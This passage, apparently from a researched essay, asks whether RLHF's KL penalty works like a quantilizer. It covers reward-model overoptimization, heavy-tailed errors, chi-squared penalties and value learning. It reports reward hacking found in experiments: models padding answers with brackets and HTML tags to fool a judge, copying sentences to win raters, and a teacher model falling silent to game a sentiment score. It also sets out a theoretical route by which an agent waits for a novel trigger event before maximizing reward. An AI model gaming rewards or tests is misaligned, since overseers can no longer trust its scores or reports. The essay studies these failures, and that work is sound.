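reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formulas imply that the entire gain in true reward is lost at four times the KL divergence at which true reward peaks under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second curve also fits direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which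 train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model drifted less, but its true reward at any given divergence stayed about the same. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and true reward, because penalized models earned more proxy reward at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be very sensitive to their training settings. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether they had quantified the equivalence to early stopping, which is hard to judge from the graphs.

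If the result holds generally, the penalty protects a model only if the developer knows when to stop optimizing, and the developer can't tell from the proxy reward, which is still rising at that point. But the experiments aren't evidence for quantilizers either. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n caps how much likelier any answer can become, and its true reward also fell. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, because at n = 1,000 the bound on harm is a thousand times the original level.

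In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimated how much drift is useful. They proved that with M human comparisons and K nats of drift, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Drift beyond about log M nats therefore does not increase the possible gain, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by at most about 2.3 nats. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward when the labels contained no noise. However, the theorem assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a model on the reward.

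### Rare errors with enormous scores

The worst case for a KL penalty arises with heavy-tailed distributions rather than bell curves. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the proxy reward as true value plus an error that can be heavy-tailed. They proved that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

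The proof uses policies that make extreme scores slightly less rare. If the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains at least about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Only one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, but a policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times gains about as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence, which is about 10 nats for the same gain at either threshold.

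The second policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes unless true value is also heavy-tailed. If harms can be enormous too, the rare answers might make the average much worse. A 0.1-quantilizer would give the one-in-10¹⁸ answers at most one time in 10¹⁷ and would gain almost nothing from them.

Making q very small can remove this advantage. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is quantilization with a q that shrinks as the threshold rises. When errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the reference policy's average as q shrinks. Even then, Taylor's limit on harm still holds for any particular q.

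The KL penalty works if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises it without bound. Light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model scores unusually good and unusually bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet nearly all the answers with the highest scores are mediocre, so the gain in true value eventually vanishes as selection for score gets stronger.

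Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that ordinary RLHF doesn't run into the worst case, but nobody can search all possible strings. Gao and colleagues nonetheless saw true reward fall, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably because errors and true value are not independent in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

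Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its rewards to a fixed range. The agent then has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Even if the limit on reward worked perfectly, the reference policy might not be trustworthy. A pretrained model imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy kept close to an imitation can behave in ways those people never would.

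The first problem is the direction of the divergence. Pretraining teaches the imitator to give high probability to what people do, which makes the divergence from people to the imitator small. If people never take some act, and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time but otherwise matches them, this divergence is only about 0.01 nats. A KL penalty uses the divergence from the trained model to the imitator, which is zero if the model copies the imitator exactly. But the divergence from that model to people is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an act that people never take.

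Cohen and colleagues' full argument has four steps. First, a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation lacks the data to rule out many acts that people would never take, so it leaves some probability on them. Second, a reinforcement learning agent can find those acts and make them much more likely. Third, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, meaning that a short computer program can describe them. Fourth, a good imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, because it gives more weight to simple explanations of what it has seen.

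Their theorem makes this precise for an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts normal behavior, there is a second program that predicts the same behavior until some event that has never happened, such as the first email to a particular address, and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so if the second is b bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and follow the second program from then on, with a total KL divergence of about 0.7 nats per extra bit. This total does not depend on how long the agent keeps maximizing reward.

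More training data hardly helps. It uses up the simplest new events, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and it assumes an ideal imitator, which no real model is.

Cohen and colleagues then tested the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The base model played a student in a conversation, and a trained copy played the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because a weak one stopped restraining the teacher once it found a good strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They instead built in a strict limit on KL divergence over the whole conversation,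 set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With 20 nats, the teacher mostly learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to score. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish the pattern and needed little more to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher also drifted toward silence, but less completely. A judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the 20-nat teacher to the base model in 11.3 percent of comparisons and the 10-nat teacher in 15.3 percent.

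The experiment supports three of the four steps. It does not confirm the third, because silence is simple but earns high reward for unrelated reasons. Cohen and colleagues kept only three runs at each budget, after dropping a 10-nat run that had learned too little, and the harm was only that the teacher was rude. Still, the teacher got worse even under a limit on drift that was stricter than the usual penalty.

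A quantilizer that used the same imitator as its trusted distribution would inherit the same errors. Taylor's limit would be relative to the harm the imitator does, however well the people it imitates behave. The quantilizer's cap would still help, but only if the designer kept q well above the rate of the imitator's errors. A drift of ten nats is enough for a policy to always show a behavior that the imitator shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations repeatedly say nothing even that often. If the imitator does fall silent that often, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations would do so at most once in 2,200. A policy with the same average drift as that quantilizer, 2.3 nats, could fall silent 29 percent of the time. But a quantilizer with q of one in 22,000 could fall silent every time.

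Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of human behavior and gives each act the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If the set contains the true model of the people, a policy within a KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the people. The same change would restore a quantilizer's guarantee relative to the people, provided it asked for help whenever the acts' probabilities added up to less than q. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

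### Penalties that bring back the cap

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reference policy but replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large changes in odds more heavily. Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) under the trained model, while the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the average ratio is 10. Any policy with an average ratio of at most 10 can take an act that the reference policy takes once in a million times at most about 0.3 percent of the time. This limit is much looser than the quantilizer's one in 100,000, but much tighter than the 20 percent that the corresponding KL limit allows.

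The chi-squared divergence is the right measure because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error on the trained model's answers is at most ε times the square root of the average ratio. An average ratio of 100 therefore allows an average error of up to 10ε. The KL divergence gives no such limit, since it can be small even when the average ratio is enormous.

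χPO, a method from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, changes one line of DPO's code to add a chi-squared term to its implicit KL penalty. At the optimum, no answer is more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model, where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that cap is 11, close to the 0.1-quantilizer's cap of 10. With the KL penalty alone, the cap would be about 22,000.

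When χPO and DPO were compared on summarizing Reddit posts, they performed about equally well at a standard setting with one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5 percent for χPO and 55.8 percent for DPO. After four passes, χPO had fallen to 48.0 percent and DPO to 38.0. With four passes and a penalty a tenth as strong, χPO still won 51.6 percent of the time, while DPO won 0.5 percent. The main advantage of χPO is therefore that it holds up better under long training, especially when the penalty is weak. Another team, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), later found in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that χPO was only slightly better than DPO at summarization and somewhat worse at writing positive film reviews.

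Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a well-chosen n can be optimal if the reference policy gives enough probability to good answers, but that a large n leads to exploitation of the reward model. In the worst case, the shortfall in true reward grows with the square root of n. For example, a reward model with a typical error of 0.05 could be perfect on 99 percent of answers and wrong by 0.5 on the rest. Best-of-100 will usually draw at least one misjudged answer and, if the model overrates such answers, will probably pick one. The same typical error could also come from an error of 5 on one answer in 10,000, which best-of-10,000 would usually draw.

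Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged best-of-n more favorably by measuring win rate against the reference policy instead of average true reward. By this measure, a well-tuned best-of-n is essentially optimal, but too large an n still leads to exploitation. To prevent this, they penalize a policy only where it makes answers more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. They prove that the best policy under this penalty samples from the reference policy's top 1/M of answers by proxy reward, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, this means drawing many answers and choosing at random among the top 1/M of them, and drawing more does not make the result worse.

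Sriraman and Block's proof uses the same step as Taylor's. If no answer becomes more than M times as likely, the rate at which the reward model misjudges answers can grow by at most a factor of M. So in 2026, theorists looking for a remedy for overoptimization in language models arrived at a cap on how much more likely any answer can become, which the ordinary KL penalty lacks. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain dominant wherever developers can tune n. Win rate is also a weak test of safety, because a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss.

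### What the penalty did prevent

Defenders of the KL penalty can reply that it has been necessary. Without it, models exploit reward models in crude ways. Lambert lists answers that are longer and more confident but no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that score well because of quirks in the reward model's training. The model that learned to repeat "Paris" failed in the same way.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the penalty helps. They trained a small language model to summarize posts, using either an ordinary reward model or a pessimistic one, each with and without a KL penalty. A larger model then compared the summaries with human ones. They made the second reward model pessimistic by training it further to give low scores to the answers that best-of-64 would pick using that same reward model, while still predicting the raters' choices. This tends to lower high scores that the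 raters' choices don't support.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty (divergence) | Win rate without KL penalty (divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the summaries much worse than the starting model's (25.6 percent). This fits Gao and colleagues' finding, since early stopping would presumably also have prevented a drift of 192.6. With the pessimistic reward model, however, the penalty made the results slightly worse, and the best policy in the table was about 10 to 12 times as far from the reference policy as the penalized ones. Large drift is therefore harmful only when it leads the trained model to produce outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately, and a KL penalty is an indirect way to prevent that.

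Preventing gibberish is also a much smaller achievement than restraining a capable agent. The arithmetic supports the forum commenter who doubted that the penalty does much to restrain long-term plans. Suppose an agent reaches a point where the reference policy would choose a harmful plan once in a thousand times. Always choosing that plan adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence. If the agent then carries out the plan as the reference policy would have after the same choice, it adds no more. Changing the style of a 500-token answer by 0.1 nats per token adds 50 nats, about seven times as much, although the change may be harmless.

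Gao and colleagues also noted that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget. The Mixtral experiment provides some evidence for this. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, the drift per token shrank, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They advise developers to track the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

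The penalty does restrain some plans. It is large for a plan that requires many steps the reference policy would almost never take, and it rules out any plan that includes a step with zero probability. But it is small for plans that the reference policy can already carry out and rarely starts. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, whose 2024 work Kwa and colleagues describe, suggest limiting how much training changes the situations an agent ends up in, since a penalty on individual actions can fail to limit that change. Their proposal is closer to a limit on plans, but if the limit is still a KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors can make it fail in the same way.

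## Why did labs add the KL penalty, and do they still use it?

The mathematics behind the KL penalty is older than the quantilizer, which Taylor described in 2015. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective used to train language models to papers by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov from 2005 and 2007. They studied control problems in which a controller is penalized for departing from its default behavior. But researchers began applying this objective to pretrained sequence generators only after 2015, so alignment ideas could have influenced that step.

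### The reasons researchers gave

The first application was to music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to teach a second network some rules of melody, such as staying in key. In the original network's output, 63 percent of notes were in overly repetitive passages. Reinforcement learning reduced this to almost zero. A network trained on the rules alone, with no penalty for diverging from the frozen copy, chose notes that were nearly as improbable under that copy as random ones.

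Jaques and colleagues wanted the penalty because "the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted," and because it preserved variety and what the network had learned from real songs. When they also applied the method to drug-like molecules, they saw that a model could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and they fixed this by changing the reward. They cite Todorov and Kappen but not Taylor.

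OpenAI brought the method to large language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on human comparisons and credited the penalty to Jaques's work. They used it to keep the model's answers varied, to keep the model from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their writing tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Some of the researchers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, already worked on AI safety and may well have known about quantilizers, but their explanation of the penalty doesn't mention quantilizers.

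The LessWrong commenter who said the field reached quantilization "by accident" is right that the KL penalty didn't come from quantilization, but only partly right about why labs added it. One reason was to keep outputs coherent. Another was that a learned score becomes unreliable on unusual answers, which is a small-scale version of Taylor's worry. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization for using the penalty to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward.

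InstructGPT made the KL penalty part of the standard recipe in 2022. Its developers also kept training the model on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Regularization* quotes their reason, which concerned capability rather than safety. They wanted "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets," meaning standard tests of language ability.

On this evidence, the KL penalty fails the descent test for adoption of quantilizers. It probably fails the counterfactual test too, because even without Taylor's paper, researchers had the mathematics, a working example and a reason to use the penalty.

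### What the first settings allowed

The settings that Ziegler and colleagues chose also suggest that they weren't aiming for anything like a quantilizer's cap. For summaries of Reddit posts, they set β to 0.03 after scaling the reward to a standard deviation of 1. Under the optimal policy for this β, the odds of an answer over one that scores one standard deviation lower rise by a factor of exp(1/0.03), or about 300 trillion. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a β this small would still be a poor choice for limiting changes in odds.

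In the writing tasks, they instead set a target divergence of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. A controller adjusted β by up to 2 percent at a time to reach it. They did this because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made experiments hard to compare. The model wrote only about 24 tokens at a time, so 10 nats allowed a drift of about 0.4 nats per token.

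The penalty did not stop the model from exploiting its raters either. The best summarizers copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for the posts and 84 percent for the articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were also using it as a quick check for accuracy. Language models fall into copying easily, so a penalty on unlikely text does little to discourage it.

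### Who still uses the penalty

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still penalize divergence from a reference policy as of 2026. Practice differs in verifiable-reward training, where a program checks the answers.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that combines training for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, with a KL penalty in the objective. DeepSeek's researchers found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. They therefore tune the penalty for performance.

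Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that other developers have gone further. The team behind GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement." Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy. But Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Kimi team as an example of keeping a KL penalty for stability. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different models or different kinds of penalty.

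The most informative case is TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert helped develop. His team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets β to zero. This is close to an ideal case for the retention test, because the developers knew the penalty had a protective effect and gave it up for performance. But the penalty protected against failed training runs, and TMax is a research recipe, so the case is better evidence of what engineers prioritize than of how they would treat a known safety measure.

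All of these recipes come from developers who release their models' weights, so they don't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest models. OpenAI's 2019 and 2022 recipes are a poor guide to its 2026 models because so much else about training has changed. The claim that developers have dropped the penalty is therefore well supported only for part of the industry, and mainly for one kind of training.

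### Staying near the last step

Developers who drop the penalty usually still limit how far a model moves, but they measure the movement from the version that wrote the current batch of answers. To save time, they have the model write a large batch and then update it several times on that batch, so by the later updates it differs slightly from the version that wrote the answers. The software that generates text quickly may also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Both gaps make the updates less reliable, and long tasks make the problem worse. In TMax, instability increased once an agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below five.

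The remedies discard samples that have become too stale. For each answer that scored below its group's average, DeepSeek compares the probabilities its tokens had when the model wrote them with their current probabilities. If the average log ratio of old to current probabilities exceeds a threshold, training ignores the answer. Lambert describes similar filters in GLM-5 and Kimi that apply to single tokens. A method called DPPO also works token by token, but it estimates the divergence between the old and current distributions directly, because simple probability ratios are very noisy for rare tokens.

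These limits are sometimes called trust regions, which could mislead someone looking for quantilizers. "Trust" here refers to the accuracy of the next update. If each update makes a behavior 5 percent more likely than it was just before, a behavior that begins at one in a million reaches one in two after about 270 updates, though no single update looks alarming. DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and nothing in such a limit pulls the model back to where it started. If the model has already learned to cheat, a limit around its latest version preserves the cheating.

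Jaques and colleagues made this distinction in 2016, noting that an earlier control method measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy, whereas theirs measured it from a fixed network trained on data. Only a fixed reference resembles Taylor's trusted distribution.

The same distinction matters when interpreting experiments that favor KL penalties. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to reorder or transform short sequences, with a reward only for a perfect result. Removing the KL penalty from a standard algorithm raised the error rate from 14.5 to 66.6 percent on sequences of seven tokens. But these networks started from random parameters, so there was no trusted model to stay near, and the penalty measured divergence from the latest version that had generated samples. The result is therefore good evidence for limiting how much the model changes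 at each step, but not for keeping it close to a trusted starting point.

Some developers compromise with reference resets, keeping a KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference policy with the current model. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can improve performance on summarization, as judged by a larger reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. They also helped two other models but made almost no difference to a fourth. In theory, several rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a weaker penalty, but in these experiments no weaker fixed penalty did as well as resetting.

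### What happens when researchers remove it

Whether the penalty helps depends largely on how easily a model can exploit flaws in its reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the answers and their format. In others, a small language model given the correct answer judged correctness. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

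| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and hardly affected the larger one. When it came from the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty performed far worse than before training. Unpenalized models had learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and the KL penalty prevented the worst of this. The results for the larger model come from single runs, but they fit the pattern in industry, where developers have mostly dropped the penalty when the reward is hard to exploit.

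Gradient regularization did best in every column. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters. The idea is that errors in a reward often form narrow peaks, where a small change in an answer, such as an extra bracket, greatly raises the score. True quality usually changes more gradually, so a model that avoids sharp peaks should avoid many of the errors. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions, though text is discrete, and warn that the method could steer a model toward a broad region where the reward is wrong.

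Gradient regularization addresses the problem quantilizers were meant to solve, but it doesn't use a trusted distribution or limit how likely a rare act can become. If companies replaced the KL penalty with it, they might prevent reward hacking better, but their training would be less like Taylor's mechanism.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found evidence for and against the KL penalty in verifiable-reward training, using the original model as the reference throughout. When models learned only from their own fresh answers, a weaker penalty gave higher scores on mathematics. When they learned from answers written by outdated versions of themselves, training without a penalty became unstable, and two of the four ways of applying the penalty prevented this. Penalizing divergence from the original model can therefore also provide the stability that developers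 now seek by limiting how outdated those answers can be.

Another option is to apply the penalty selectively. Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps a penalty but reduces it wherever the original model was unsure what to write next. This version beat the standard one on addition problems. It gives the model more freedom to explore, but an unsure original model also leaves room for odd behavior.

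### Where the penalty would fit quantilization best

Verifiable rewards create an especially close match between the KL penalty and a quantilizer. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and let A be the chance that the base model answers correctly. The optimum under the penalty multiplies the probability of each correct answer by

exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

This is always less than 1/A, however weak the penalty. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers and rescaled, which he calls the filtered model. The filtered model is a quantilizer with q equal to A.

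Without the KL penalty, every policy that always passes the checker earns the same reward, including one that gives a single answer every time. Suppose a base model solves a programming problem one time in ten and, one time in a million, writes a program that cheats to pass the tests. With the penalty, the optimal policy cheats at most once in 100,000 attempts. Without it, a policy that always cheats is also optimal.

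Dymetman also argues that the match is fragile in practice, because a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly. When it can't, the objective at very small β tends to favor networks that concentrate on a few correct answers over those that keep the base model's variety. The cap is also weak on hard problems, as it is with rewind-and-repeat. Still, the mapping has its best theoretical support in verifiable-reward training, where developers most often remove the penalty.

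### A penalty in name only

Even a recipe that lists a KL penalty may not impose the penalty its formula describes. Developers can't add up the divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from the tokens the model writes. Shah and colleagues examined two common estimators, either of which can go into the reward or directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

The simplest estimator is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and it works as intended in the reward. If developers put it directly into the loss, its average effect is exactly zero when the model learns from answers it has just generated. The KL term then adds noise without restraining the model, and several of the runs became unstable.

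GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, popularized a different combination, which puts a less noisy estimator of the KL divergence into the loss. Training with it is stable, but Shah and colleagues show that at each token its gradient works to reduce the divergence with the trained model and the reference policy swapped. This matters for safety because, as with imitations of people, the swapped divergence can stay small even if the model sometimes does things the reference policy never would.

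*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction that restores the intended gradient. DeepSeek says the old version led to noisy updates and unstable training. Shah and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 19 percent higher, in relative terms, on science questions outside its training domain when the log ratio was in the reward than it did with GRPO's usual version. So for a time, a popular implementation lacked the feature that most resembles a quantilizer's avoidance of unfamiliar actions, and DeepSeek fixed it to make training work better.

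### Closeness that nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (2026), a paper by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal that Lambert summarizes, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Many policies can do well on a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. This appears to happen because the model learns from its own answers, so training mostly strengthens things it already does. Models that drifted less also lost less performance on old tasks, and divergence measured on the new task alone explained 96 percent of the variation in that loss.

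If this tendency were complete, it would produce a quantilizer, because of all the policies that always answer correctly, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. But the tendency is far from complete, and staying closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does is a modest standard. Dymetman cites several studies in which verifiable-reward training reduced the variety of a model's solutions, sometimes so much that the base model solved more problems when both had many attempts. In Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment, the unpenalized model drifted more than 190 nats from its starting point.

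The measure of forgetting is also a poor guide to rare harms. It uses the KL divergence in the opposite order from the penalty, with the original model first, so an act that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.01 nats. A model could keep all its old skills and still acquire a dangerous new behavior.

This tendency shouldn't count as adoption. It doesn't limit the odds of any particular act, it didn't come from alignment research, and no company decided to keep it. Developers could also lose it without noticing, for instance by adding more supervised fine-tuning or running reinforcement learning for longer. It may still make models safer, and risk forecasts should account for it. But if unplanned side effects of training counted as adoption, the adoption record would no longer show whether publishing an alignment proposal changes what companies do.

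## Is a reward model a learned model of human values?

Reward modeling has a clearer link to older alignment ideas than the KL penalty does, because the alignment researchers who developed it named value learning as an influence. But a reward model gives each answer a single score, without the uncertainty that was central to value learning. This difference matters most when people disagree or when there is little evidence behind the score.

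### An agent that is unsure what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave an early formal version of the idea. Instead of one utility function, Dewey's agent has a probability distribution over many, along with a rule for updating that distribution on everything the agent has seen and done. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains how the agent chooses. It considers each possible future history h, how likely an action a is to lead there, and how plausible each utility function U would be after that history. It then takes the action that maximizes

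Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions.

The weights P(U | h) are the ones the agent would have after seeing all the evidence in the history. The post's example is a drone that can bring a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 percent probability to the person wanting it at home. Flying straight there is worth 0.6. If the drone can easily check the person's calendar first, it will deliver to the right place nearly every time, which is worth almost 1. The formula therefore gives the drone a reason to check, although nobody programmed it to.

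Dewey's formula does not specify where the distribution and the updating rule come from. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, posed the wider problem of building a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. If operators tell a very capable system to cure cancer, nothing in that goal rules out kidnapping people to experiment on. Even a system that understood what its operators meant would need a reason to act on it. Soares compares a system that lacks such a reason to people who know that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

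Soares considered training a system on outcomes that people have labeled good or bad, much as developers train a network to recognize cats. But if every happy person in the training data is real, the data do not show whether animatronic figures that imitate happiness are just as good. A safe learner would have to notice that its data leave this question open and ask its operators about it. Soares had no method for this, and imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether brains matter only after its programmers have lost interest.

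Soares also warned that a system could satisfy its operators' preferences by manipulating them into wanting something easier to provide. Designers can't simply forbid the system from influencing people, because every question it asks influences them a little.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the CIRL game. The human and the robot see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter θ. This parameter represents what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior belief about θ and updates it as the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally even if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its belief about θ.

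The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that simply took this as a preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

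Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no robot were learning from them, so it doesn't account for deliberate teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared teaching demonstrations with expert performances in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Robots that saw the teaching demonstrations earned closer to the best possible reward.

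The game is hard to solve because a planner has to consider every way the human's action might depend on θ. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth without losing the optimal solution. Their method also works when the human is not perfectly rational. It made larger games solvable, but they were still far simpler than a conversation.

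### How much an AI would have to learn

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano distinguishes two aims for an AI that learns what people want. In the ambitious version, the AI learns a person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person dies. In the narrow version, it learns the smaller goals the person is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

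Christiano thought that most safety researchers had the ambitious version in mind and dismissed the narrow one too quickly. Some everyday goals are surprisingly broad, such as staying in control of the AI systems we use and understanding our own values better. An AI that learned these goals could pursue them with great skill, leave the largest questions to people, and keep asking its users as circumstances changed. But Christiano acknowledged that a very capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that it was unclear whether narrow value learning would be enough for such a machine.

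The narrow version is the fairer standard for judging whether a reward model is a learned model of human values. A score for chatbot answers might reflect what a person wants from a particular answer, but few people would claim that it reflects the person's preferences about the distant future.

### From the assistance game to reward modeling

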